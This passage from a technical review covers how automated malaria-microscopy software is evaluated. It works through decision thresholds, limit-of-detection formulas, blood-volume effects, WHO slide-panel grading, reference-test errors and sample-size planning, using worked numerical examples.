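Published figures allow a rough version of this comparison for three systems. For Yang and colleagues' system, the table uses 12.5 photographs per patient, the average in their test, and an assumed 20 white cells per photograph. The system's false positives came from infected patients, so some may be parasites that the expert missed.

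| | Uzun Ozsahin and colleagues, thin | Yang and colleagues, thick | Delahunt and colleagues (2019), thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity per object | 95.4% | 98.4% | not comparable |
| False positives per µL | 230,000 | 3,000 | 1,600 |
| False positives per parasite present at 100 p/µL | 2,300 | 30 | 16 |
| Volume per patient (µL) | not stated | 0.03 | 0.004–0.016 |
| Perfect reader's limit at that volume (p/µL) | unknown | about 100 | 190–750 |

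The thin-smear classifier and the phone software differ by three percentage points in specificity, but their false positives per microlitre differ by a factor of more than 70. The 2019 thin-film system has the fewest false positives, but it examines so little blood that even a perfect classifier would miss many patients with 100 parasites per microlitre.

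## Setting the decision threshold and estimating the limit of detection

A clinic can set the decision threshold to allow for a constant background of false positives, but the background varies from patient to patient. In their paper on metrics, Delahunt and colleagues use the size of that variation to set the threshold and estimate the limit of detection (LoD).

### The procedure

The method has two settings. C is the score above which the software labels an object as a parasite, and T is the number of these objects per microlitre at which it calls the patient positive.

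1. Set aside a validation group of uninfected patients with both clean and dirty slides, and a group of infected patients if there are enough.
2. Pick a value of C and run the software on all their slides.
3. For each uninfected patient, divide the number of flagged objects by the volume of blood examined. These are the values of F.
4. For each infected patient, calculate S, the share of the annotated parasites that the software flagged.
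5. Set T = mean(F) + 1.65 × SD(F), where SD is the standard deviation across patients.
6. Estimate LoD = 3.3 × SD(F) ÷ mean(S).
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for other values of C, and keep the one with the lowest LoD, together with its T.
8. Freeze both settings, run the software on new patients, and report patient-level sensitivity and specificity.

If infected patients are scarce, researchers can calculate S on the training patients, but the software will probably do better on slides it has already seen.

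The method needs relatively little data because S can be estimated from heavily infected patients, who have enough parasites to give a stable figure. Measuring the LoD directly would require many field slides with parasite densities close to it, which are hard to find. Delahunt and colleagues suggest simulating such slides by erasing some of the parasites from the images of a more heavily infected patient. For example, removing 90% of the parasites from a slide at 1,000 p/µL leaves the equivalent of 100 p/µL against the same background.

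### Where the two formulas come from

If F is normally distributed across uninfected patients, about 95% of them will have a value below the mean plus 1.65 standard deviations, so a threshold at that point gives 95% specificity. The rule comes from a thick-smear system that the same group described earlier (Mehanian, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2017, in *Computer-Automated Malaria Diagnosis and Quantitation Using Convolutional Neural Networks*).

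In an infected patient with P parasites per microlitre, the software flags about S × P parasites plus some false positives. False positives help these patients over the threshold, so the hardest infections to detect are those on very clean slides. On the cleanest 5% of slides, the false positives number at most mean(F) − 1.65 × SD(F). For the software to detect the infection even there,

S × P + mean(F) − 1.65 × SD(F) ≥ mean(F) + 1.65 × SD(F)

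The mean cancels, leaving S × P ≥ 3.3 × SD(F). Dividing by the average S gives the LoD.

For software with a mean F of 60 per µL, an SD of 20 and an average S of 0.9, T is 60 + 33 = 93 flagged objects per µL, and the LoD is 66 ÷ 0.9, or about 73 p/µL. At that density the software detects 66 parasites per µL. On an average slide the total is 126 flagged objects per µL, well above the threshold. On a very clean slide with 27 false positives per µL, the total is 93, exactly at the threshold.

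A clinic that accepts 90% specificity can replace the first 1.65 with 1.28. T falls to 86 and the LoD to 65 p/µL.

The formula can also be solved for the largest SD(F) that meets a target LoD. An LoD of 100 p/µL with an S of 0.9 requires an SD(F) of at most 27 per µL. On a thin smear, this means the standard deviation of the false positive rate between patients can be only about 5 per million red cells.

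*EMFE*'s classifier is far from that target. With about 68 cells per healthy person and a 4.1% error rate, the number of false positives would vary by chance alone with an SD of 1.6 cells, equivalent to 120,000 parasites/µL. At a sensitivity of 93%, the estimated LoD is about 420,000 parasites/µL.

### Why the spread matters more than the average

Suppose two hypothetical programs both have an S of 0.9. Program A has a mean F of 600 and an SD of 20, while program B has a mean of 60 and an SD of 60. Program A produces ten times as many false positives, but its LoD is 73 p/µL, against 220 for program B. Program A's threshold of 633 accounts for its large background, which varies little between patients. Program B's background is lower on average but can be 60 on one healthy person's slide and 150 on another's.

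Program A could exist only if it examined a lot of blood, because false positives are themselves subject to chance. In 0.1 µL it would flag an average of 60 harmless objects, and a Poisson count of 60 has an SD of nearly 8. Per microlitre that is 77, almost four times the SD in the example. More generally, unless false positives are spread more evenly than chance would spread them,

SD(F) ≥ √(mean(F) ÷ V)

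Program A would have to examine at least 1.5 µL. Software that examines 0.1 µL and must keep its SD to 27 or less can have a mean F of at most about 74 per µL, even if every slide is equally clean.

A high mean false-positive rate can show that software is far from ready. Yang and colleagues' phone system produced about 3,000 false positives per µL and examined roughly 0.03 µL per patient. At that rate and volume, chance alone would give an SD of about 316 false positives per µL between patients. Since the system found about 80% of parasites, its LoD could not be much below 1,300 parasites/µL, assuming that healthy slides produce false positives at the same rate. Delahunt and colleagues find that the mean and the SD tend to rise together, so reducing the average number of false positives usually lowers the LoD.

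### When a few slides are much dirtier than the rest

Real values of F often do not follow a bell curve. In Guemas and colleagues' study, for example, most uninfected people had no false positives at all. For distributions like this, Delahunt and colleagues replace the mean with the median and measure the spread separately on each side:

T = median(F) + 1.65 × SD_R(F)

LoD = 1.65 × (SD_L(F) + SD_R(F)) ÷ mean(S)

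The right-hand spread, SD_R, is the standard deviation of the patient values above the median combined with their mirror images on the other side of the median. SD_L is calculated the same way from the values below the median.

Suppose that 11 healthy people have F values of 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80, 120 and 200. The mean is 60 and the SD is 54, so the original formulas give a T of 148 and, with an S of 0.9, an LoD of 197 p/µL. These formulas also imply that the cleanest slides have about −28 false positives per µL, which is impossible. Using the median of 40, an SD_L of 19 and an SD_R of 83 instead raises T to 176 and lowers the LoD slightly, to 187 p/µL. The higher threshold allows for the dirty slides, and the left-hand spread is smaller because a slide cannot have fewer than zero false positives.

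A simpler option is to set T at a percentile of F, such as the 95th. This assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but only the few dirtiest slides then determine the threshold. Researchers can also plot the values and choose T by eye. Delahunt and colleagues say that this can give the best results in the field, because it follows the actual slides most closely. Choosing by eye also makes it easy to fit the threshold to a few unusual patients, so the final test on new patients matters even more.

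### Choosing the object cut-off and the threshold together

The table adds a stricter cut-off and an SD for each point to the earlier invented FROC curve. The last column uses a formula from the next subsection to allow for the chance that a 0.1 µL sample contains fewer parasites than expected.

| Cut-off | S | Mean F | SD(F) | T | LoD (p/µL) | LoD with 0.1 µL examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
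| Low | 95% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,650 | 3,470 | 3,500 |
| Medium | 85% | 200 | 100 | 365 | 390 | 420 |
| High | 60% | 20 | 16 | 46 | 88 | 133 |
| Very high | 35% | 5 | 8 | 18 | 75 | 153 |

Raising the cut-off from medium to high loses more than a quarter of the detected parasites but improves the LoD more than fourfold, because the spread of F falls much faster than S. Choosing C to maximize sensitivity per parasite would therefore produce a much worse diagnostic test.

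The very high cut-off performs better under the simple formula, but the high one performs better in the last column. At 75 p/µL, a 0.1 µL sample contains an average of 7.5 parasites, of which software with an S of 35% detects an average of 2.6. With a threshold equivalent to two flagged objects, the software would miss nearly one in five patients at that density. The simple formula doesn't account for samples in which, by chance, the software detects fewer parasites than average, so it can lead to a cut-off that is too strict.

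The best cut-off for diagnosis may also be wrong for counting parasites. To estimate a patient's parasitaemia, Delahunt and colleagues subtract the average background and divide by the average sensitivity:

estimated parasitaemia = (flagged objects ÷ V − mean(F)) ÷ mean(S)

The relative error from misclassified objects is approximately SD(S) ÷ mean(S) + SD(F) ÷ (mean(S) × P), where S is sensitivity, F is false positives per µL and P is parasites per µL. If SD(S) is 0.1 at both cut-offs, the error at 10,000 p/µL is 13% with the medium cut-off and 17% with the high one. At 100 p/µL, it is 129% with the medium cut-off and 43% with the high one. The software could therefore use a high cut-off to decide whether the patient has malaria and a lower one to count the parasites in a heavy infection.

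### What examining more blood can do

The basic LoD formula does not include V, the volume of blood examined. For perfect software, it gives an LoD of zero, or 1 p/µL in an optional version that adds 1 to the numerator. But as the previous section showed, even a perfect reader who examines 0.1 µL cannot achieve an LoD below about 30 p/µL.

Delahunt, Mehanian and Horning (2024), in *Reducing Poisson error can offset classification error*, the published version of their paper on sampling, add the missing chance variation. Their example has an S of 0.85 and an SD(F) of 10 per µL, for which the basic formula gives an LoD of 39 p/µL. They calculate how many parasites a sample must contain for the software to cross the threshold on a very clean slide:

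parasites needed = 3.3 × SD(F) × V ÷ mean(S)

They then find the density at which 95% of samples contain more parasites than that number. A 0.2 µL sample needs more than 7.8 parasites, so at least eight. At 70 p/µL, it contains 14 on average and at least eight in 97% of cases, which confirms their statement that 0.2 µL is enough for an LoD of 70 p/µL.

They also state that an LoD of 50 p/µL "is not feasible" with this software, but by their own method, examining 1 µL of blood is just enough to reach it. A 1 µL sample must contain at least 39 parasites to count as positive, and at 50 p/µL about 95.3% of samples do. Examining 1 µL means covering 8,000 white cells, or some 3,200 of Autoscope's fields of view, which may be impractical in a clinic, but a standard thick smear contains enough blood (6 µL). Only densities below 39 p/µL cannot be detected reliably with this software at any volume.

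Their calculation is also stricter than it needs to be. It requires the software to succeed when the slide is among the cleanest 5% *and* the sample is among the 5% with the fewest parasites. Few patients have both kinds of bad luck, so the software would detect more than 95% of patients at the calculated LoD. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, and the condition becomes

S × P − 1.65 × √(SD(F)² + S × P ÷ V) = 1.65 × SD(F)

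Solving it for P gives

LoD ≈ (3.3 × SD(F) + 2.7 ÷ V) ÷ mean(S)

For a perfect reader, this approximation reduces to 2.7 ÷ V, close to the exact 3 ÷ V. It is least accurate for very small samples. The table compares the two calculations for the same software.

| Blood examined (µL) | White cells | Perfect reader's LoD | LoD, both worst cases together | LoD, errors independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
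| 0.0625 | 500 | 48 | 101 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 30 | 78 | 71 |
| 0.2 | 1,600 | 15 | 66 | 55 |
| 0.3 | 2,400 | 10 | 61 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 8,000 | 3 | 50 | 42 |
| Unlimited | | 0 | 39 | 39 |

If errors are independent, examining about 0.3 µL of blood is enough for a limit of detection of 50 parasites/µL, which is only slightly more than a technician examines in 100 thick-smear fields.

Examining more blood lowers the LoD of imperfect software, but with diminishing returns. Going from 500 to 1,600 white cells lowers the LoD from 90 to 55 p/µL, while going from 2,400 to 8,000 lowers it by only 8. After that, the remaining error comes from differences between slides, and only better software or more consistent slides can reduce it. In the worked example with an SD of 20 and an S of 0.9, examining 0.2 µL gives an LoD of about 88 p/µL instead of 73.

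Some field evidence is consistent with this. Delahunt and colleagues report that in a Peruvian trial an automated system did markedly better at the clinic where it examined more blood, though the two clinics may have differed in other ways.

### How far to trust the estimate

Delahunt and colleagues call the basic formula a good but "slightly optimistic" guide to the real LoD. The reasons are chance variation in the sample, the assumed bell curve, and the use of an average S for every patient.

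To allow for differences in S, they suggest subtracting a multiple of SD(S) from the mean in the denominator. If S averages 0.9 with an SD of 0.1, subtracting 1.65 SDs raises the LoD in the worked example from 73 to 90 p/µL. This again assumes that unfavorable values of S and F occur together. If S and F vary independently, the LoD rises only to about 76. It would rise to 93 with an SD(S) of 0.25, so very uneven sensitivity does matter.

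Averaging S across species can cause a larger error. If the average includes many *P. vivax* patients, the estimated LoD for *P. falciparum*, which is harder to detect, will be too low. Researchers can avoid this by calculating S and the LoD separately for each species.

Delahunt and colleagues say that a lower estimated LoD consistently accompanied better diagnosis in their held-out patients and field trials. They base this on their own experience and do not publish the supporting figures in the paper. Their group also wrote the software for the automated microscopes it studied, Autoscope and EasyScan GO, and their employer, Global Health Labs, funded the paper. Anyone can check the algebra, but researchers using other devices still need to confirm that the estimate matches real performance. The group acknowledges that its systems fell short of clinical requirements in the field.

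### Why each clinic may need its own threshold

Clinics use different stains and prepare slides differently, so the distribution of F can vary between clinics. Suppose the software from the worked example moves from a clean clinic (mean F 60, SD 20) to a dirtier one (mean 150, SD 50), and S stays at 0.9. The table shows the results of using the same threshold at both clinics, without sampling noise. The middle row comes from pooling equal numbers of uninfected patients from both.

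| T used at both clinics | Clean clinic: specificity | Clean clinic: LoD | Dirty clinic: specificity | Dirty clinic: LoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 (set at the clean clinic) | 95% | 73 | 13% | 28 |
| 202 (set on pooled patients) | nearly 100% | 195 | 85% | 150 |
| 233 (set at the dirty clinic) | nearly 100% | 228 | 95% | 183 |

The clean clinic's threshold would give 87% of the dirty clinic's healthy patients a false positive result. The LoD of 28 in that row is meaningless because the software calls almost everyone positive. Using the dirty clinic's threshold at the clean clinic would more than triple the LoD there. Pooling the patients gives an overall specificity of about 93%, even though specificity at the dirty clinic is 85%.

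With separate thresholds, both clinics reach 95% specificity, but the dirty clinic still has an LoD of 183 p/µL instead of 73. Accepting 90% specificity there would lower it only to 163. A local threshold limits false alarms but makes the clinic miss more light infections. Repeating the search for C on local slides might recover some of the lost sensitivity.

Delahunt and colleagues argue that when software fails on dirty slides, the weakness lies largely in the software rather than in slide preparation. Human readers regularly diagnose such slides, except in extreme cases.

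Uninfected patients provide no information about S, so evaluating a detector on them alone can miss problems at a new clinic. The sensitivity of Guillon and colleagues' detector halved at one new hospital, which would have doubled the LoD if the spread of F had stayed the same. The evaluation therefore also needs some local infected patients, though they can have many parasites.

### Other ways to reach a patient result

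The simplest alternative is to require a fixed number of flagged objects, as in the rules tested in *EMFE*. A threshold per microlitre, T, instead adjusts to the volume of blood examined, V, because the number of flagged objects required is T × V. A T of 93 per µL requires about 10 flagged objects in 0.1 µL and 19 in 0.2 µL.

*On-Device Multi-Species Malaria Detection with Uncertainty-Calibrated Slide-Level Aggregation* (Seidu, Issah and colleagues, including Delahunt, 2026) describes a phone app for thick smears that uses soft counting. The app adds up the confidence scores of its detections instead of counting every detection above a cut-off as one parasite, so detections with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 add 1.2 to the total. Because the scores are below 1, the totals are too low, so the researchers used validation images to set correction factors of 1.306 for parasites and 1.128 for white cells.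 The app multiplies the totals by these factors, then calculates the parasitaemia with the usual formula.

On simulated slides of 10 images each, this method's estimates had a correlation of 0.951 with the true parasitaemia, compared with 0.905 for ordinary counting, and the average underestimate fell from 15.0% to 4.5%. Ordinary counting overcounted white cells by 20% but parasites by only 5%, which made the estimated parasitaemia too low.

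The app also calculates a 95% interval for each estimate by resampling the slide's images 1,000 times. The intervals contained the true value for 80% of the simulated slides with five images each, 88% with 10 and 94% with 15.

The app prompts the user to stop photographing once it has at least three images and the interval around the parasite density estimate is narrower than 500 p/µL or 30% of the estimate, whichever is larger. This rule is risky for patients with few parasites. The test images contained an average of only 1.2 white cells each, so three images cover about 0.0005 µL of blood. At that volume, even a perfect reader's LoD is about 6,400 p/µL, and 95% of patients at 100 p/µL would have no parasites in the three images. If the software also detected nothing, every resampled estimate would be zero, the interval would have zero width, and the app could stop. A rule for diagnosis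 therefore also needs a minimum blood volume. The researchers found that intervals in their simulation usually stayed too wide to meet the rule, and they call for a test on consecutive images from real use.

A single false detection with a confidence of only 0.1 in those three images would add nearly 300 p/µL to the estimate. Soft counting therefore still needs a decision threshold based on healthy people, for example the mean plus 1.65 SDs of their soft counts per microlitre. Seidu and colleagues could not set one, because each of their 2,739 images belongs to one of the four parasite species. They report no patient-level sensitivity, specificity or LoD.

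They also had no patient codes, so each simulated slide mixed images from different patients. They argue that real slides would give equal or better correlations, but the correlations could also be worse, because mixing patients averages out the effect of a dirty slide. The interval can also miss errors that affect a whole slide, because it measures how much images from one slide differ from each other. If stain debris covers the slide, every image will be wrong in the same way and the interval may be narrow.

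Researchers also use "limit of detection" for different quantities. Lebel, Jeyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Remoscope*, describe a portable device that photographs unstained blood as it flows through a thin cartridge. They tested it at 601 clinic visits in Uganda and defined its LoD as the mean plus three SDs of the results from samples with no parasite DNA, which came to 95.1 p/µL. Under the method above, this is a decision threshold. A patient whose true density is exactly 95 p/µL would test above the threshold only about half the time, so the density at which the device detects 95% of patients must be higher.

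The device examined an average of 243,623 red cells per visit, or about 0.05 µL of blood, so even a perfect reader would have an LoD of about 60 p/µL. Lebel and colleagues report 83% sensitivity and 96% specificity at the 95 p/µL threshold, counting people with less parasite DNA than that as negative. They used the same visits to calculate this threshold, to choose among several cut-offs for single cells, and to test the device. These figures are therefore probably somewhat better than the device would achieve on new patients with both settings fixed in advance.

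## Choosing patients, the reference test and the sample size

Lebel and colleagues reported 83% sensitivity in Uganda, partly because they counted anyone with less than 95 p/µL of parasite DNA as uninfected. The same device would have had a lower sensitivity if they had counted those people as infected. Every patient-level score depends on similar choices about whom to test, which reference test to use, and how many people to enrol.

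### How the patients change the sensitivity

Delahunt and colleagues warn that patient-level sensitivity can mislead unless researchers also report the infected patients' parasite densities and the specificity on uninfected patients. Finding every infected patient should be trivial if they all have more than 1,000 p/µL, but even a good system will miss many if they all have fewer than 50 p/µL.

The table shows one hypothetical device used in a hospital, where most infected patients have heavy infections, and in a community survey, which finds many light infections.

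| Parasite density (p/µL) | Infected people the device detects | Share of the hospital's infected patients | Share of the survey's infected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| 100–1,000 | 85% | 15% | 35% |
| Over 1,000 | 99% | 80% | 25% |
| Sensitivity for the whole group | | 93% | 67% |

A survey team can learn almost nothing from a paper that reports only the 93%. If the paper also reported the detection rate for each density band, the team could calculate the 67% before buying the device.

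Sensitivity also means little without the specificity at the same threshold. The classifier in *EMFE* flagged at least one cell from each of the 150 infected people, but also from 43 of the 50 uninfected people.

Species matters as much as density. *P. falciparum* is harder to detect than other species at the same density because its circulating parasites are mostly young ring forms. The parasites in one patient also tend to be about the same age, so a blood sample may contain only young rings.

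This is a particular problem for devices that look for haemozoin, a pigment that accumulates as the parasite matures. According to Delahunt and colleagues, such devices are very sensitive to the other species but can miss even heavy *P. falciparum* infections. They do better on *P. falciparum* grown in the laboratory, where the parasites are of mixed ages. High sensitivity in cultured blood, or in patients with *P. vivax*, is therefore weak evidence that a device will detect *P. falciparum*, the species most likely to kill, in patients.

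The rules for enrolling patients can also remove difficult cases. *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of miLab™ for detection of malaria parasites* (Addae, Awortwe-Quaicoe and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 300 consecutive feverish patients at three health facilities in Ghana. Consecutive enrolment is good practice because it prevents researchers from picking the clearest cases. But the study excluded anyone who had taken antimalarial drugs in the previous 48 hours. Drug treatment turns rings into the dark dots that software confuses with debris, so the results may not hold for patients who have already treated themselves. Only 38 of the 300 patients were aged five or under, although young children account for most malaria deaths.

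Uninfected participants should be feverish people from the clinics that will use the device, and their slides should be prepared there. Healthy volunteers with clean slides would make the specificity look too high.

### The WHO test for microscopists

Developers often compare their software with WHO's standard slide test for human readers. The second version of WHO's *Malaria Microscopy Quality Assurance Manual* (2016) describes a panel of 56 slides, with ten minutes for readers to examine each one.

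Forty-two of the slides test whether the reader can detect parasites and name the species. Twenty of these are negative. The other 22 have 80–200 p/µL, close to the density that a clinic needs to detect. Ten of them have *P. falciparum*, eight have *P. malariae*, *P. vivax* or *P. ovale*, and four have two species. The remaining 14 slides test counting and have *P. falciparum* at 200 to 100,000 p/µL. PCR, which copies parasite DNA until there is enough to detect, confirms the species on each slide, and several expert microscopists check the density. An earlier version of the panel, which some device studies use, has 20 positive detection slides instead of 22 and 15 counting slides instead of 14.

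A reader's level is the lowest of their three grades for detection, species identification and counting. A count passes if it is within 25% of the reference count. The last column of the table comes from *Towards harmonization of microscopy methods for malaria clinical research studies*, which adds a limit on false positives for readers in research.

| Level | Detection | Species | Counts within 25% | False positives (research only) |
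|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90–100% | 90–100% | 50–100% | 2.5% or less |
| 2 | 80–89% | 80–89% | 40–49% | 5% or less |
| 3 | 70–79% | 70–79% | 30–39% | 10% or less |
| 4 | below 70% | below 70% | below 30% | over 10% |

The detection grade combines the positive and negative slides. Level 1 requires 38 correct answers out of 42, so a reader could reach it with four false alarms among the 20 negative slides, a specificity of 80%. Under the research limit, however, even one false alarm in 20 (5%) is too many, so a Level 1 research reader can make none.

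Chance variation in parasite counts explains much of the apparent leniency of the counting standard. At 300 parasites/µL, a reader counting against 500 white cells will see about 19 parasites on average, so even a perfect reader would land within 25% of the true density only about 70% of the time.

### Why a level does not transfer to other slides

The levels depend on the panel's mix of slides. The invented device detects 93% of infected hospital patients. Suppose it detects 70% of those with 80–200 p/µL and has a specificity of 95%. It would then get about 34 of the 42 slides on the WHO panel right, or 82%, which is Level 2.

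*Diagnostic Accuracy of Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Malaria Diagnostic* pooled ten studies with 6,754 patients and found an average sensitivity of 89.2% and specificity of 89.7%. It equates these figures with Level 2. Addae and colleagues compare their device's 94.2% sensitivity with Level 1. Neither comparison is valid, because the patients were not a WHO panel. In the Ghanaian study, 59 infections had parasite densities from both the device and microscopy, and about three quarters of these had more than 3,000 p/µL by microscopy, whereas positive slides in the WHO detection test have at most 200 p/µL.

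Even a panel modelled on WHO's can differ from it in ways that affect a device's grade. Horning, Delahunt and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of a fully‐automated system on a WHO malaria microscopy evaluation slide set*, tested the EasyScan GO microscope on a set based on the earlier version. Their set had seven low-density *P. falciparum* slides instead of ten, and one mixed infection instead of four. Most of the slides with other species had more than 1,000 p/µL, and one had 10,184. The device earned Level 2 for species, but the researchers say it would probably have earned only Level 3 on a set that matched the template.

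For detection, the device got 33 of 35 slides right (94.3%), which is Level 1. Both errors were among the seven low-density *P. falciparum* slides. The researchers argue that the unusual densities did not affect this grade, since the other species are easier to detect. The arithmetic supports this, because the device would still score about 93% if it missed the same share of ten low-density *P. falciparum* slides and found the other ten infections.

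The small number of slides is a bigger concern. The 95% interval for 33 correct out of 35 runs from 81% to 98%, which covers both Level 1 and Level 2. Horning and colleagues recommend testing a system on several sets. Their device also took an average of 54 minutes per slide, while a human candidate is allowed ten.

Two other features of the WHO test limit what it shows about software. The panel's slides are of high quality, so a good grade does not show that the software can handle a clinic's dirtiest slides. Under the current rules, human candidates practise on 18 of the slides before the final test. If developers used those slides to tune their software, they would be testing it on its training data.

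### PCR and infections too sparse to see

PCR is more sensitive than microscopy largely because it tests more blood. Addae and colleagues extracted DNA from 200 µL of blood and used a twelfth of it, equivalent to about 17 µL of blood, in the first reaction. Their device examined 200,000 red cells, or 0.04 µL. At 5 parasites/µL, 17 µL of blood contains more than 80 parasites, but 0.04 µL contains none about 82% of the time.

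Infections that PCR detects and microscopists miss are called submicroscopic. *Plasmodium falciparum with pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletions in asymptomatic malaria infections* reports that PCR detected 1,450 infections in Kenyan surveys of 9,120 people, and that microscopists missed 852 (59%) of them. Software that agreed with those microscopists on every slide would have had a sensitivity of 41% against PCR. About four in five of the infected people had no symptoms. Microscopists missed a smaller share among the feverish patients in Ghana, where they found 89 of the 104 infections that PCR detected.

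PCR is a demanding reference for microscopy. If the software has low sensitivity against PCR, it may be overlooking parasites, or the examined blood may have contained none.

### When the microscopist is wrong

A single microscopist is a weaker reference. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* points out that an individual reader's accuracy is usually unknown, and that ignoring a reference test's errors can make a new test look worse than it is.

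Suppose that 1,000 people with fever visit a clinic and 200 are infected. Of those 200, 160 have enough parasites to see on a slide. The device detects 150 of those 160 and none of the other 40 infected people. It also flags 40 of the 800 uninfected people. The table shows how these results would look against three reference tests. The expert panel finds all 160 visible infections, and the single microscopist finds a random 112 of them. Neither wrongly reports an infection.

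| Reference test | Infected according to the reference | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR | 200 | 75% | 95% |
| Expert panel | 160 | 94% | 95% |
| Single microscopist | 112 | 94% | 90% |

When the single microscopist is the reference, the device appears to give 85 false alarms instead of 40. The extra 45 are infected patients whom the device detected and the microscopist missed.

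However, if the microscopist and the device miss infections in the same people, the reference can make the device look more sensitive than it is. If all ten visible infections that the device missed were among the microscopist's 48 misses, the device's sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Such overlap is plausible because both have trouble detecting the same faint, sparse parasites.

A microscopist who sees parasites that aren't there lowers the device's apparent sensitivity instead. *Global patterns of submicroscopic Plasmodium falciparum malaria infection* gives microscopy an average specificity of 98.4% against PCR. At that rate, the microscopist would wrongly report 13 of the 800 uninfected people as infected. The device would correctly report about 12 of them as uninfected, but the study would count those as missed infections. The device's apparent sensitivity would fall from 94% to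 about 85%.

The effect grows with the number of infections that the reference misses. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, a study of tests for a bacterial disease, gives a hypothetical example with 1,000 infected and 1,000 uninfected people. If the reference finds 60% of the infections and gives no false positives, a new test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95% would appear to have a specificity of only 69%.

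The Ghanaian study shows how large the effect can be. Of the 104 infections confirmed by PCR, one routine microscopist found 91, a second found 62, and the device found 98. The second microscopist therefore missed at least 36 of the infections the device found. With that microscopist as the reference, these would count as false positives, and the device's specificity could not have exceeded 84%, compared with 99% against PCR.

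### Blinding, second readers and adjudication

Researchers can reduce reference errors by having two people read each slide without knowing each other's result, the device's result or the PCR result. A reader who knows that the device found parasites will probably search longer, so the reader's result will agree with the device's more often than it should. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Malaria Diagnostic* reports that it was unclear whether blinding had been adequate in four of the ten studies reviewed.

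In Ghana, a third reader with a WHO Level 1 certificate settled disagreements between the two routine microscopists, a procedure called adjudication. Adjudication identified 89 of the 104 infections and produced four false positives. This was slightly worse than the better routine reader alone, who found 91 infections and had no false positives. Adjudication cannot recover an infection that both readers miss, and the third reader can also be wrong. It mainly protects a study from relying on a poor reader, since nobody knows beforehand which reader will be better.

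An expert should re-read the slides on which the human readers disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. If the expert re-reads only the slides on which the device and the microscopist disagree, the device's score can rise but not fall, because every correction turns an apparent device error into a correct answer, and slides on which both were wrong are never checked.

Another approach treats no test as the truth. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* (Gonçalves, Subtil and colleagues, 2012) applied it to rapid test, microscopy and PCR results in 3,317 records from São Tomé and Príncipe. Three tests with yes-or-no results can produce eight patterns, such as positive on PCR and negative on the other two. The model estimates the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that best explain how many people show each pattern.

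The simplest version has seven unknowns, and the eight counts provide just enough information to estimate them. It assumes that the tests make their errors independently, but two microscope-based tests do not, because both miss sparse infections. *All that glitters is not gold* recommends such models for parasitic diseases and notes that they can allow for linked errors. Allowing for them adds unknowns, so researchers need more data, such as results from several populations.

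PCR combined with blinded expert reading is usually the most informative reference test for a device study. PCR shows how many infections the device missed, and the expert readings show which of those a good microscopist would have found. Researchers who want to count only infections above a certain density, as Lebel and colleagues did, should fix that density before seeing the device's results.

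### Slides with no visible parasites

The study in Benin by Bourriez and colleagues shows that the choice of reference test determines what software can learn. Microscopists had called all 632 slides negative, so software trained on their readings would have had no positive examples to learn from. The best model could reach 62% accuracy only because quantitative PCR (qPCR) had identified half of the slides as coming from infected people.

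The researchers sensibly photographed equal numbers of slides from both groups each day, so that the model could not use changes in lighting to tell the groups apart, and kept all ten photographs from a slide in the same fold. Accuracy stayed above 60% with only five photographs per slide, which suggests that the signal is spread over the smear. With 632 slides, the 95% interval for accuracy is roughly 58% to 66%, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

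That interval is still somewhat optimistic, because the researchers compared many combinations of networks and methods for merging the photographs on the same four folds, then reported the best one. A new group of patients would probably give a lower figure.

The researchers call the model's 62% accuracy encouraging because microscopy alone reaches only 43.5%, but the two numbers measure different things. The 43.5% is microscopy's sensitivity among all infected people in the larger Beninese survey that supplied the slides, where qPCR found infections in 53.8% of people and microscopy in 23.4%. The 62% is the model's accuracy on a balanced group that excluded every infection visible to microscopists. On that group, microscopy has a sensitivity of zero and an accuracy of 50%.

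The survey figures also show that the model would be of little help to a clinic. About 40% of the people whom microscopists called negative were infected according to qPCR. With the model's sensitivity of 67% and specificity of 57%, a positive result would raise the chance of infection from 40% to about 50%, and a negative result would lower it to about 28%.

The researchers suggest that some of the model's false alarms may be real infections too sparse for qPCR to detect. The study cannot check this, because qPCR is its only reference test. That would require testing more blood from those people or testing them again later. The study found a weak difference between the two groups' red cells, but it cannot show that malaria caused the difference in any one person or that the model would work at another site.

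### Missing labels on cells

Reference errors also affect scores for individual objects. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Malaria I*, describe BBBC041, a public collection of thin-smear photographs in which annotators marked the infected cells but only some of the healthy ones. A detector trained on these labels learns to treat unmarked cells as background, and any unmarked cell that a detector finds counts as a false positive.

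Suppose a photograph contains ten parasites and the annotator marks eight. The software finds nine, including both unmarked ones, and makes no false alarms. Measured against the annotator's labels, it has seven correct detections, two false positives and one miss. Its precision comes out as 78% instead of 100%, and its sensitivity as 87.5% instead of 90%. Missed labels are another reason to measure false positives on slides from uninfected people.

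### How many patients a study needs

A patient-level score needs a confidence interval based on the number of patients. If software correctly calls all 50 uninfected patients negative, its specificity is 100%, but the 95% interval extends down to 93%, so it could wrongly flag as many as one uninfected patient in 14.

To plan a study, researchers choose the proportion they expect (p) and the margin of error they can accept (d). The number of patients is then approximately

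n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Estimating a specificity of 95% to within 3 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.03², or 203 uninfected patients. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points requires 139 infected patients.

In a clinic where 10% of feverish patients have malaria, a study would need to enrol about 1,390 to find 139 who are infected. The roughly 1,250 uninfected patients would be enough to estimate specificity to within about 1.2 percentage points, so the number of infected patients determines the sample size. By chance, about half of studies this size would find fewer than 139, so a team that wants to be 90% sure of reaching the target should enrol about 1,550. At 5% prevalence, the enrolment of 1,390 would double to 2,780.

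Addae and colleagues planned for a margin of 10 points. They had 104 infected patients, which gave a 95% interval for sensitivity of 88.0% to 97.3%.

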